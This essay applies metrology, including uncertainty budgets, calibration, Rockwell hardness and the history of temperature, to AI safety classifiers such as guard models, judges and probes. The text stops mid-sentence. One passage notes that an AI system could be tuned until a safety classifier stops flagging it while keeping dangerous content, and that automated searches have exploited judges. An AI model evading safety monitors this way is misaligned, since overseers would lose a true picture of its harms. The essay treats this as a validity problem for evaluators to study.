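# Safety classifiers as measuring instruments with stated uncertainty

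## What metrology requires of an instrument, and what a safety classifier does

A safety classifier is a trained model that assigns a piece of text to a class, such as harmful or harmless, deceptive or honest, refusal or compliance. AI developers use safety classifiers to block dangerous requests and to score safety tests with thousands of conversations, too many for people to read. They usually report the results as plain numbers, for example that a model complied with 12% of harmful requests, or that a new version gives half as many harmful answers as the old one.

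The numbers a safety classifier produces look like measurements. Metrology, the science of measurement, has strict rules for when a number can be relied on as a measurement, and most of them concern the instrument and the definition of what it measures. It is unclear how many of these rules can apply to a classifier, particularly when people disagree about what "harmful" means.

### The terms metrologists use

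Metrologists take their terms from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body run by eight international organisations, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. The third edition of its *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, or VIM (JCGM, 2012), defines the concepts. Its *Evaluation of measurement data: Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, or GUM (JCGM, 2008), explains how to calculate and report an uncertainty.

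The measurand is the "quantity intended to be measured", which can differ from what the instrument responds to. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod whose specified length is its length at 20 °C. In a workshop at 23 °C the rod is slightly longer, so the reading needs a correction even if the ruler is perfect.

Error is the measured value minus a reference value. A laboratory can find a thermometer's error by checking it against a far better one. In ordinary use the error is unknown, because finding it would require already knowing the right answer. Ehrlich's *Overview and Rationale of the 3rd Edition of the International Vocabulary* compares the second and third editions of the VIM. The second defined error against a "true value". The third changed this to "reference value", which let the word cover the laboratory case, where the error is a known number.

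Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the information used. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an introduction to the GUM's several parts, describes it more simply as the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring. Uncertainty is not the same as error, and a result with a large uncertainty may by luck be almost exactly right. More worryingly, a result with a small stated uncertainty may have a large error, because a systematic effect that nobody has noticed adds to the error without changing the stated uncertainty.

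### Calibration and traceability

JCGM defines instrument calibration in two steps. A laboratory first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the values of measurement standards, including the uncertainties in both. It then uses that relation to convert later readings into measurement results. Calibration does not change the instrument. Changing the instrument so that it reads correctly, for example by turning a screw, is adjustment, and the VIM warns in a note against confusing the two.

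Wise (1994), in *Assessment of Uncertainties of Liquid-in-Glass Thermometer Calibrations*, describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calibrated glass thermometers. Staff put a customer's thermometer in a stirred liquid bath next to a platinum resistance thermometer. They read the platinum thermometer three times and the glass one twice, and reported the difference between the bath temperature and the average glass reading as the correction. They also calibrated some of NIST's own thermometers in the same baths and compared the corrections with earlier ones to see whether the process still worked. The correction at 0 °C for one of these check thermometers stayed between +0.125 and +0.130 °C over two months in 1976.

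The platinum thermometer was itself calibrated on the International Temperature Scale of 1990, which ties temperatures to reproducible physical states such as the triple point of water. A result is traceable when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a stated reference. Each calibration in the chain adds to the uncertainty. NIST's platinum thermometer contributed about 0.001 °C, and the uncertainty for the best glass thermometers for the range 0 to 50 °C was 0.018 °C.

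NIST has since stopped calibrating glass thermometers, but it still compares industrial probes with a platinum standard in the same way. NIST's *Industrial Thermometer Calibrations* (2009) lists an uncertainty for each type of probe and each temperature range. According to a footnote, the figures for digital instruments exclude the readout device, so a customer who relies on the display has to account for the readout's uncertainty separately. JCGM also points out that a traceable result can still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain a mistake.

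### One reading, worked through

In an illustrative example, several readings from one thermometer average 20.4 °C. The calibration certificate gives a correction of −0.3 °C at this temperature, so the corrected value is 20.1 °C. Three sources of doubt remain. Metrologists express each as a standard deviation, which they call a standard uncertainty.

| Source | Basis for the figure | Standard uncertainty |
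|---|---|---|
| Calibration certificate | The laboratory's stated ±0.10 °C, divided by its coverage factor of 2 | 0.05 °C |
| Repeat readings | Scatter of the readings, for their average | 0.03 °C |
| Drift since calibration | Change between earlier certificates | 0.04 °C |

If the sources are independent, the owner of the thermometer combines them by squaring, adding and taking the root:

√(0.05² + 0.03² + 0.04²) = √0.0050 ≈ 0.07 °C

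Multiplying by a coverage factor of 2 gives the expanded uncertainty, and the result is 20.1 ± 0.14 °C. When the possible values are roughly normally distributed, such an interval covers the measurand with a probability of about 95%. The report should include the coverage factor because the next user needs it to recover the standard uncertainty, as the owner did with the certificate.

A table like this, together with the rule for combining its rows, is an uncertainty budget. The scatter in the repeat readings is assessed by what the GUM calls a Type A evaluation, which uses the statistics of a series of observations. The certificate and the drift are assessed by Type B evaluations, which use any other kind of evidence, including informed judgement. The rule treats both types the same way. The budget also shows how much each improvement would help. Removing all scatter from the readings would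 only reduce the combined uncertainty from 0.071 to 0.064 °C.

Wrongly assuming that errors are independent can greatly understate the combined uncertainty. In the GUM's example, a technician calibrates ten resistors of 1,000 ohms against one standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, then connects them in series. Root sum of squares gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the total. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because all ten resistors share the same error from the standard, so the errors add up instead of averaging out. A classifier that misjudges a certain style of writing will misjudge it every time, so treating those errors as independent would also understate the uncertainty.

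The ±0.14 °C also depends on what the thermometer's owner meant to measure. Suppose it was "the temperature of the room", and the air temperature varies from place to place with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The combined uncertainty is then about 0.31 °C, and a perfect thermometer would reduce it only to 0.30 °C. JCGM calls the contribution from this variation definitional uncertainty. It results from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand", and it is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that measurand can achieve in practice. Reducing it requires a more detailed definition, such as the air temperature at the centre of the room, one metre above the floor, at noon, but that is a different measurand with its own definitional uncertainty.

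How much detail the definition of a quantity needs depends on the purpose of the measurement. The GUM explains that one has to specify the temperature and pressure to measure a metre-long steel bar to the nearest micrometre, but not to the nearest millimetre. The GUM is mainly concerned with well-defined quantities that have an essentially unique value, so applying its arithmetic to a classifier assumes that the classifier measures such a quantity.

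### What a safety classifier does

Most safety classifiers first give a text a score, often between 0 and 1, and then use a threshold to turn that score into a label. For instance, a text that scores 0.5 or above might be labeled harmful. Three kinds of classifier are common in AI safety.

A guard model screens the prompts or responses of another AI system against a safety policy. It is often a language model, and its score can be the probability it assigns to answering "unsafe". In an evaluation, a judge decides whether a response meets a criterion such as "harmful". Judges are frequently general-purpose language models working from written instructions, and some return only a label or a grade. The same model can serve as guard or judge, but a guard's error blocks a harmless user or lets an attack through, while a judge's errors shift the published rate of responses that meet the criterion.

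A probe works on different material. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list *x*, multiplies it by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Researchers use probes to look for properties such as deception, which may leave no mark in the text itself.

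When a laboratory tests water for mercury, someone else has already set the permitted concentration, and the laboratory only compares its result with that limit. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with satellite images, where analysts use experience to choose the brightness at which a pixel counts as cloud. The choice of threshold then adds its own uncertainty. Thresholds for safety classifiers are mostly chosen by judgment too. Unlike a fixed rule, these classifiers are also trained, and errors in the training labels carry over into every later prediction.

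### Counting the errors

To find out how often a classifier errs, one runs it on a calibration set, a group of texts that already have reference labels, usually from human annotators. The set might contain 1,000 responses, of which annotators labelled 100 harmful and 900 harmless (the numbers are again illustrative).

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
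| Classifier flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Classifier passes | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of harmless texts that it passes, 810/900 = 0.90. Youden's J is their sum minus one:

J = 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70

The name comes from W. J. Youden, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). A perfect classifier has a J of 1. A classifier with a J of 0 flags harmful and harmless texts at the same rate, so its labels don't help tell them apart. Such a classifier can still have high accuracy. One that never flags anything would label 90% of the texts correctly, while the classifier in the table labels 89% correctly.

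An evaluation without reference labels would show only the totals on the right. The classifier flagged 17% of the responses, but only 10% of all responses were harmful. If the threshold is lowered until sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.70, the classifier flags 360 responses, and the apparent harm rate for the same set of responses rises from 17% to 36%.

The error rates also have uncertainties. With only 100 harmful texts, the sensitivity has a standard uncertainty of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04 from sampling alone. The specificity has a standard uncertainty of 0.01, and combining the two by root sum of squares gives about 0.04 for J. This is a sound Type A evaluation, but it covers only sampling error. It leaves out errors in the reference labels and any differences between the calibration texts and those in the next evaluation.

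### Two meanings of "calibration"

Machine-learning researchers usually mean something different by "calibration" than metrologists do. A classifier has good probability calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 should have the reference label "harmful". Instrument calibration, the metrologist's sense, means establishing how readings relate to reference values, whatever that relation is.

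A classifier can have well-calibrated probabilities and still fail to separate harmful texts from harmless ones, or the reverse. If it scores every text in the table 0.10, its probability calibration on that set is perfect, since exactly 10% of the texts are harmful, but the scores are useless because they are all the same. If it instead scores every harmful text 0.60 and every harmless one 0.55, the scores are badly off as probabilities, but a threshold between them separates the classes without error. A metrologist would accept the second classifier as an instrument once its certificate recorded what 0.60 and 0.55 correspond to.

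In machine learning, to "calibrate" a classifier often means to change its scores, for example by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant fitted to labelled data. In the VIM's terms this is adjustment, and the adjusted instrument still needs a calibration. For a classifier, that would mean measuring sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set, stating their uncertainties, and using them in a statistical correction formula to estimate the number of harmful texts from the number of flags.

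### The missing parts

Metrologists have begun to treat trained models as part of their subject. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) of the UK's National Physical Laboratory treat a trained model as a measurement model, the calculation that leads from inputs to a result. They insist that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. Before stating a safety classifier's uncertainty, however, someone would have to supply three things that a thermometer's owner can take for granted.

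Metrology requires a defined measurand, the quantity to be measured. A developer's written safety policy is the obvious candidate for defining it, though policies differ between companies and companies revise them. The measurand could be the class of a single text or the share of harmful texts in a specified set. The choice matters because the share is a number, while JCGM does not apply the word "measurement" to unordered classes.

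A measuring instrument also needs a reference to check it against. Adel and colleagues describe a temperature sensor with a small metal ingot built into it. The sensor drifts in high heat, but the ingot melts at a known temperature, so each melting can be used to check how far off the reading is. A classifier's reference labels would have to be as dependable as that ingot, or at least have a known uncertainty. The labels in the table above were assumed to be correct.

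The traceability chain might run from the policy to the annotators' instructions, then to their labels, to a large judge model checked against those labels, and to a small classifier trained on the judge's output. Documenting such a chain is feasible, but putting an uncertainty on each link is harder. The chain would also need to end in something that other laboratories accept, which under the VIM can be a measurement procedure instead of a physical unit. Whether annotators' instructions could ever be accepted as such a procedure is an open question.

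## Hardness and temperature: physical quantities measured before they were defined

Metrologists already accept a procedure as the end of the traceability chain for the hardness of metals. Factories test hardness constantly, although the number they get has no definition apart from the test. Temperature was once in a similar position. People used thermometers for about two centuries before thermodynamics defined temperature independently of the thermometer. Rockwell hardness still has no such theoretical definition, but laboratories have learned to agree on how to measure it.

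### A number that only the test defines

Stanley P. Rockwell invented his hardness test in 1919 while working in a ball-bearing plant. Low (2001), in *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials*, a guide for users of the test, describes how it works. On the C scale, which is meant for hard steel, a machine presses a diamond cone with a rounded tip into the metal. It starts with a small force of 98 newtons (the weight of 10 kg), which pushes the tip past dirt and surface flaws, and measures the depth. It then raises the force to 1,471 newtons (150 kg), holds it, goes back to the small force and measures the depth again. The hardness number comes from the difference between the two depths, *h*, in millimetres:

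HRC = 100 − *h* / 0.002

Each point corresponds to 0.002 mm of depth, so if the tip ends up 0.08 mm deeper, the hardness is 100 − 40 = 60 HRC.

Physics does not determine these forces, this cone or the number 100. The same piece of steel gets a different number under a different force, and the standards organisation ASTM recognises thirty Rockwell scales with different combinations of force and tip. Low points out that there is no independent way to measure Rockwell hardness. There is also no natural object with a known hardness to use as a reference, as melting metals are used for temperature.

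The VIM classes such quantities as ordinal. JCGM's *1.26 ordinal quantity* covers quantities "defined by a conventional measurement procedure" that can be put in order but not added or subtracted. Its examples include Rockwell C hardness and abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five. Steel at 60 HRC is harder than steel at 30 HRC, but it makes no sense to call it twice as hard. The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps ordinal properties among the measurable quantities and puts unordered classes in a new chapter on "examination".

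### How laboratories came to agree

If the procedure defines the quantity, then every detail that affects the result belongs in the definition. *Rockwell Hardness HRC Scale Definition*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), fixes the cone angle at 120° and the tip radius at 200 micrometres. It also sets the duration of the full force at 5 seconds and the temperature of the metal at 23 °C. Some values are still ranges. For example, the machine may take 1 to 8 seconds to add the extra force, because the right time depends on the metal.

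A national institute builds a machine to this definition and uses it to certify steel blocks. Commercial laboratories use those blocks to check their own machines, then certify more blocks, which factories buy to check their machines. A certificate might give a block's hardness as 25.3 ± 0.4 HRC.

The United States had no national hardness test blocks until June 1998. According to Quality Digest, some companies refused to buy American test blocks for that reason. When NIST released its first blocks, its scale differed from the one American industry had been using, most of all for very hard steel. Low reports that some users had to get a new diamond before their machines would pass. American industry had been following a slightly different convention, so it would be odd to say it had been wrong about the hardness of steel.

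National scales differed too. Polzin and Schwenk (2002), in *World-wide Unified Scales for the Rockwell Hardness Test with Conical Indenters*, report that twelve laboratories in eleven countries calibrated the same 74 blocks. The results differed enough that an international working group set out to tighten the definition. Low, Germak and colleagues (2021), in *Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes*, explain that the group's members varied one detail of the test at a time to see how much it changed the result, then tried to agree on a single value for each detail.

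The group argued most about whether to choose the steadiest test conditions, even where industry's standards did not allow them. Those conditions would have made the institutes' results more repeatable, but the institutes would have been measuring something slightly different from what factories measure. The group decided to stay within industry's limits and use the longest holding times allowed. The tip sinks quickly at first and then more slowly, so a small timing error matters less after a long hold.

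By 2009 laboratories agreed fairly well. In a comparison run by Thailand's national institute, NIMT (2009), their results for a test block ranged from 0.64 HRC below the reference value to 0.39 HRC above it. Metrologists divide each difference by the combined expanded uncertainty of the result and the reference value, and count a score between −1 and 1 as agreement. The scores in this comparison ranged from −0.34 to 0.52.

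Work on defining hardness continues. The Brinell test, a related method, measures the width of the dent left by a ball pressed into the metal. *Report of the CCM Working Group on Hardness* (Menelao, 2025) lists where the dent ends as an open question. The edge is curved, so the boundary could be the highest point of the rim, the level of the undamaged surface, or the line where the ball last touched the metal. The resulting uncertainty is definitional, so a better microscope cannot remove it.

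### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Hardness testers could settle for a convention because few of them needed more. Physicists had a harder problem because they expected temperature to be a real property of things. A thermometer shows the length of a column of liquid, and converting that length to a temperature requires a law that relates the two. To test that law, one must already know some temperatures, which takes a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

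Early makers marked the column at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly. Lecture notes on Chang's book from NYU give his figures for three liquids, each marked in this way and brought to the same temperatures:

| Mercury reads | Alcohol reads | Water reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 5 °C |
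| 50 °C | 44 °C | 26 °C |
| 75 °C | 70 °C | 57 °C |
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |

All three agree at the ends because their makers set them to agree there. At most one can be right in between, and the table doesn't show which.

One response is to deny that there is a correct answer. Eran Tal's *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers several versions of this view. The physicist Ernst Mach held that until someone chooses a standard liquid, there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly. In the 1920s, the physicist Percy Bridgman took a stronger position, operationalism, which holds that the meaning of a concept is the set of operations used to measure it. On this view, temperature measured with mercury and temperature measured with alcohol are two different concepts.

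Operationalism makes it hard to explain what scientists mean by measurement error or why they try to reduce it, because an operation that defines a quantity is automatically reliable. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that it produces too many concepts, when science needs a few that apply widely. Choosing a standard by convention avoids some of these problems, but Tal notes that real standards are less arbitrary than this suggests. Scientists choose them partly on evidence and replace them when they find better ones.

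In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault gathered such evidence without assuming a law of expansion, by testing whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when their construction varied. An object cannot have two temperatures at once, so a type of thermometer that gives two fails as a standard. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) reports that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures. Changing the density of the air in air thermometers shifted their readings by no more than about 0.3 °C.

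The test can rule out a type of thermometer, but it cannot show that a type that passes is correct, because air thermometers that all made the same error would still agree. According to NYU's notes on Chang, Regnault never established that air expands evenly, and his comparisons stopped at around 340 °C. For hotter things such as kilns, the potter Josiah Wedgwood had earlier used the shrinkage of clay pieces. His critics preferred other methods, including timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang thinks that each of their methods was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. Agreement between different methods is better evidence than agreement within one type, since different kinds of instrument are less likely to share an error.

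A definition that did not depend on any substance came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. In its mature form it uses an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. The ratio of the two temperatures is defined as the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂

If the engine takes in 400 joules and gives off 300, the temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3. Nobody can build such an engine, but Thomson showed that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same scale. He and James Joule then pushed real gases through a porous plug and measured the small change in temperature. They used this to work out how far those gases were from ideal and how to correct an air thermometer.

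They used ordinary thermometers to do this, so the reasoning was still circular. But the corrections were small, and errors in the thermometers barely affected them. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they have reason to trust a little, use it to build a theory, and then use the theory to correct the standard. Since 2019 the kelvin has been defined by fixing the value of a physical constant, without reference to any particular substance.

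### "Harmful" as the result of a procedure

An AI developer could borrow the solution that worked for hardness and define "harmful" as the verdict of one classifier with fixed weights, instructions and threshold. Or it could use the verdict reached by applying a written policy under a fixed protocol. For example, three annotators could train on the same examples, label each text separately and go with the majority.

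Hardness testing has had both kinds of definition. Any institute can build a machine to the BIPM text. The American definition that Low describes was tied to NIST's own machine with one particular diamond. Such a definition has to remain usable after the machine is replaced. When NIST brought in a new machine in 2019, it ran its certified blocks on both machines and checked the new one with blocks from another country's institute. A company can withdraw the model that a frozen classifier runs on, even though the classifier does not wear out.

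Defining harmfulness as the classifier's verdict makes measurements much more repeatable. In the earlier illustrative calibration set, the classifier flagged 17% of the responses, while the annotators found only 10% harmful. Under this definition, 17% is the correct rate for that set, sensitivity and specificity are both 1, and no correction is needed. If the 1,000 responses are a random sample of a system's output, the only remaining uncertainty is from sampling, √(0.17 × 0.83 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. Two laboratories with the same classifier and settings could compare their numbers directly.

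Panels of annotators applying the written policy can be compared in the same way as hardness machines. Suppose two panels label the same texts and report harm rates of 12% and 14%, with expanded labelling uncertainties of 1.5 and 2 percentage points. The gap divided by the combined uncertainty is 2 / √(1.5² + 2²) = 0.8, so the panels agree within their stated uncertainties.

The hardness analogy also shows which statistics to avoid. Bilson and colleagues treat a classifier's label as a nominal property, which, unlike hardness, has no order. The share of flagged responses is a proper ratio, so "half as many" is meaningful. A harm score is at best ordinal, so a response scored 0.8 is not twice as harmful as one scored 0.4. Averaging scores from 1 to 5 assumes that each step is the same size, but taking their median does not.

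### Precise and irrelevant

A definition can be repeatable and still pick out the wrong thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the absurd example of defining undesirable output as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Every laboratory would get the same count, annotators would hardly ever disagree, and the uncertainty would be close to zero, but the count would have nothing to do with safety. None of the practices described so far would reveal this fault, because they all concern how well one measures something after deciding what to measure.

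Chouldechova and colleagues, who build on a four-level account of measurement by Wallach and colleagues, distinguish the judge from the criterion it is supposed to apply. Where a company policy governs what counts as undesirable, they take the criterion to be an expert's decision on whether the response violates the policy. People want to know how often the system fails by that criterion, and the judge's verdict is an imperfect substitute for the expert's decision.

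If the frozen classifier defines what counts as harmful, it can't be wrong, which is the old complaint against operationalism. If it flags a recipe for chilli oil as a chemical weapon, the recipe is harmful by definition. Under a written policy, someone can point to the text and show that the verdict was a mistake, which is a strong reason to prefer the policy. But a policy can also be badly chosen, and people won't discover that just by following the protocol perfectly.

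### A procedure that developers can study

Publishing a procedure in full lets others repeat it but also tune things to it, a problem that hardness testing has in a mild form. Low reports a belief among some equipment manufacturers that most Rockwell machines in the United States would fail a check of their individual parts. Their owners have compensated for one faulty part by misadjusting another until the machine reads the test blocks correctly. Such a machine can give wrong readings on a different metal, or at a hardness between those of the blocks.

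A team that trains a low-compute classifier to imitate the frozen one on a published set of texts could end up with the same kind of instrument. In hardness testing, the remedy is to check the force, the tip and the depth gauge separately. A neural network has no parts with their own tolerances, so the only equivalent is to test the classifier on many kinds of text that its makers have not seen.

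Tuning the AI system to the classifier is a more serious problem. A developer could train a system until the classifier stops flagging it, but the training might change the wording of its answers and leave the dangerous content. Steel can also have a hard skin over a softer core, and ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Rockwell Hardness of Metallic Materials* warns that a test at one spot may not represent the whole part. But automated searches can try variations against a judge far more quickly and easily than a steelmaker can try surface treatments, and researchers have already used such searches to exploit judges.

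An independent institute could keep the classifier private and score responses that developers send in, much as NIST certifies hardness blocks on a machine its customers don't use. Others could then no longer repeat the measurement, and a developer who sent enough responses could still work out what the classifier reacts to. Probing a human panel in this way is slower and more expensive, which is an advantage here.

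### No thermodynamics of harm

Regnault's air thermometer was a stopgap that thermodynamics later showed how to correct. There is no theory of harm that could correct a classifier in the same way. When two conventions give different results for a text, such as an accurate description of how a historical poison worked, there is no equivalent of the ideal heat engine for determining which result is closer to correct.

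Tal describes how the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt treat what they call Ballung concepts, such as poverty or social exclusion, whose boundaries are fuzzy and shift with context. They argue that a single scale loses part of such a concept's meaning, and that the concept needs several measures or a table of indicators, chosen according to purpose. "Harmful" seems to be a concept of this kind, so there may never be a single scale that captures it. Adding a rate for instructions on making weapons to a rate for encouraging self-harm may give a number that means very little, even if each rate follows a clear convention.

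People have measured hardness for a century without such a theory, so the objection is weaker than it seems. Without a theory, developers can't claim that a convention is getting closer to the true harm rate, but they can still replace a bad convention with a better one and use part of Regnault's method. A developer could train several classifiers on the same policy with different base models and different annotators, then compare their harm rates on unfamiliar texts. If the rates are far apart, that type of classifier is unfit to be a standard. Even if they are close, the classifiers may be making the same errors, especially if their training texts came from the same source.

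### What would justify a convention

The best defence of a convention is that it predicts other things people care about. Rockwell numbers measure how far a diamond sinks, but ASTM states that they may also correlate with tensile strength, wear resistance and ductility, and it considers the test good enough for accepting commercial shipments. The hibiscus count lacks this defence, since nobody would expect it to predict anything about safety.

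The evidence for a harm rate would have to come from outcomes in which the classifier had no part. One could measure the rate for several AI systems before release and compare it with confirmed incidents per million conversations afterwards. For dangerous instructions, controlled trials could test whether novices given the flagged responses do better at a harmless stand-in task than novices given the unflagged ones. The rate should also predict these outcomes better than a trivial measure such as a count of alarming words. It should continue to predict them for new systems whose developers knew the procedure, since those developers could have tuned their systems to score well on it.

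Such evidence would be slow to collect. With only ten systems, the rank correlation between harm rate and incidents has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Serious incidents are rare and people report them unevenly. A correlation found for one kind of harm might not hold for another, just as the relation between hardness and strength differs from alloy to alloy.

Developers can also undermine the comparison by using the same classifier as a guard model. If it blocks everything it flags, every remaining incident comes from a response it passed, and the harm rate measured before release may not predict incidents even if the classifier is good. To learn whether the convention is worth keeping, a developer would need either a separate classifier for blocking, or a record of what the guard blocked and some way to judge what those responses would have led to.

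## Guard models: stating the uncertainty of a single label

A guard model decides whether to block or let through one text at a time. Stating the uncertainty of a single label is harder than stating the uncertainty of a harm rate, because "harmful" cannot be slightly too high or too low, as a number can. Metrologists have the same difficulty with blood groups, animal species and paint colours, and they still disagree about whether classifying something counts as measuring it.

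### Measurement or examination

The third edition of the VIM defines a nominal property as one without magnitude, and a note to its definition of measurement excludes such properties. Bilson and colleagues point out that the VIM offers very little as an alternative. According to a note on reference materials, "examination" of a nominal property yields a value and an uncertainty, though this "is not a measurement uncertainty". The vocabulary has no entry for "examination".

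In 2018 two international bodies, one for clinical chemistry and one for chemistry, filled the gap by taking the VIM's definition of measurement, replacing "quantity" with "nominal property" and calling the result "examination". They called the property that someone intends to examine the "examinand". Other metrologists see no need for a second word. Some NIST publications use "measurement" for both quantities and classes, and a paper from New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory favours widening the official definition to match.

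This disagreement is mostly about terminology. Under either name, a laboratory has to state which property it is determining, by what procedure and against what reference. But the GUM's mathematics requires quantities, because a standard deviation is calculated from differences between values, and labels such as "harmless" and "harmful" can't be subtracted from each other.

### Spread or doubt

A JCGM working group has been preparing a fourth edition of the VIM, with instructions to cover nominal properties more fully. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the group adapted most of the new material from the clinical vocabulary. The chapter in the draft ISO circulated has twenty entries, including counterparts to calibration, traceability and uncertainty.

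A disagreement over how to define measurement uncertainty delayed the entry on examination uncertainty. The existing definition of measurement uncertainty, taken almost unchanged from the GUM, treats it as a number that describes the spread of values. The proposed replacement was "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". The GUM's 2023 introduction already describes uncertainty in much the same way, but using this as the formal definition would have replaced a mathematical quantity with a state of mind. The VIM group worried that metrologists would not accept such a radical change. The VIM and GUM groups agreed on ten related entries but not on the one for measurement uncertainty.

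On 2 July 2025 they presented the proposal at a webinar with about 900 participants. Around 450 answered a poll. Two thirds of them favoured the new definition, and half said they needed more justification before forming an opinion. If everyone answered both questions, at least one respondent in six gave both answers. The VIM group's convenor, Charles Ehrlich, suggested that the questions had confused some people. A significant number of the group's members also thought the webinar had not presented all sides evenly, and they published their concerns in the journal *Metrologia*. Work on a fuller explanation was slow, so the group kept the old definition of measurement uncertainty and the clinical vocabulary's definition of examination uncertainty.

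The rejected wording, based on doubt, would have been more convenient for classifiers because one can doubt a label without measuring a distance between values. The old definition is based on spread, which requires such a distance. For example, 20.1 °C is closer to 20.4 °C than to 25 °C, but there is no such distance between two classes. A definition based on doubt could have covered both thermometers and guard models, whereas the old definition makes a separate entry for classes necessary.

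In January 2026 JCGM decided to send the final draft to its eight member organisations for a six-month vote. Only editorial comments could still change this edition, and the working group would save technical objections for the next one. ISO scheduled its ballot for 21 April to 14 July 2026. The outcome does not seem to be public yet. BIPM (2026) lists a meeting of the working group for 7 to 11 December, and the full committee next meets on 22 January 2027.

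### A probability for every class

For a temperature, the fullest statement of uncertainty is a probability distribution, such as a normal curve centred on 20.1 °C. Bilson and colleagues propose the equivalent for classes, which is a list with one probability per class, adding up to 1. For a guard model with two classes, the list might be 0.9 for "harmful" and 0.1 for "harmless".

They identify five sources of uncertainty that such a list should reflect. The table applies them to a guard model with invented examples.

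| Source | Example for a guard model |
|---|---|
| Training data | Annotators gave some of the training texts the wrong label |
| Class assignment | A locksmith and a burglar send exactly the same question |
| Choice of model | A guard built on a different language model would give another score |
| Model parameters | Training on a different sample of texts would produce different weights |
| New input | The guard receives a spoken message through a faulty transcript |

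For typed messages the last source nearly disappears, because the guard receives the same characters the user typed. Class assignment is a bigger problem. If the same words can be harmful from one sender and harmless from another, more training texts will not separate the two cases, and the guard would need other information, such as the earlier conversation.

A guard's own probability usually covers only some of the sources of uncertainty in the table. According to Bilson and colleagues, a neural network's ordinary output probabilities reflect uncertainty in the training data, the class assignment and the new input. These probabilities leave out uncertainty in the choice of model and in its parameters. A developer could account for some of this by training several guards on different base models and averaging their outputs. If three guards gave a text probabilities of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.65,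 the average would be 0.84, and the gap between the highest and lowest would also be useful to know.

Many users would prefer a single figure for the uncertainty. Bilson and colleagues compare seven statistics, all of which are 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and reach 1 when every class is equally likely. The most common is normalised entropy. With two classes of probability *p* and 1 − *p*, it is:

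*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.9 the two terms are 0.137 and 0.332, so the entropy is 0.47. Wilcox's variation ratio depends only on the largest probability and the number of classes *K*:

*W* = 1 − (*Kp* − 1) / (*K* − 1)

With two classes and *p* = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. So the same label has an uncertainty of 0.47 or 0.2, depending on the statistic. If the probability can be trusted, the chance that the label is wrong is 0.1, which matches neither figure. With two classes, a reader can recover the 0.9 from either statistic, so it is simpler to report the 0.9 itself.

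The choice matters more when a guard also names the type of harm. Bilson and colleagues give an example with six classes in which two predictions both assign 0.5 to the leading class. In the first, the other five classes get 0.1 each. In the second, one other class gets 0.46 and the remaining four get almost nothing. Wilcox's ratio is 0.60 for both, while the entropy is 0.84 for the first and 0.50 for the second. If the classes were types of harm, the second prediction might put 0.96 of the probability on fraud and malware together, split almost evenly between them. A human reviewer would want to know that, but neither statistic shows it. This is why Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on the whole list of probabilities when another calculation depends on the label.

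Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for a harmful message and two minutes for a harmless one. If a message has a 0.9 probability of being harmful, the expected review time is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2.4 minutes. Someone who kept only the label "harmful" would plan for exactly ten minutes.

### Land cover and heart rhythm

Bilson and colleagues tried their framework on two classifiers. The first uses the light reflected in ten wavelength bands to classify each pixel in a satellite image as forest, cropland, grassland or settlement. The images covered a 20 km by 20 km area of Scotland. Haze distorts the reflected light, so they recalculated each pixel's values 25 times with different amounts of haze and carried the variation through to the class probabilities. They trained the classifier on a tenth of the pixels from 2020 and tested it on the remaining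 pixels in images from 2020 and 2021.

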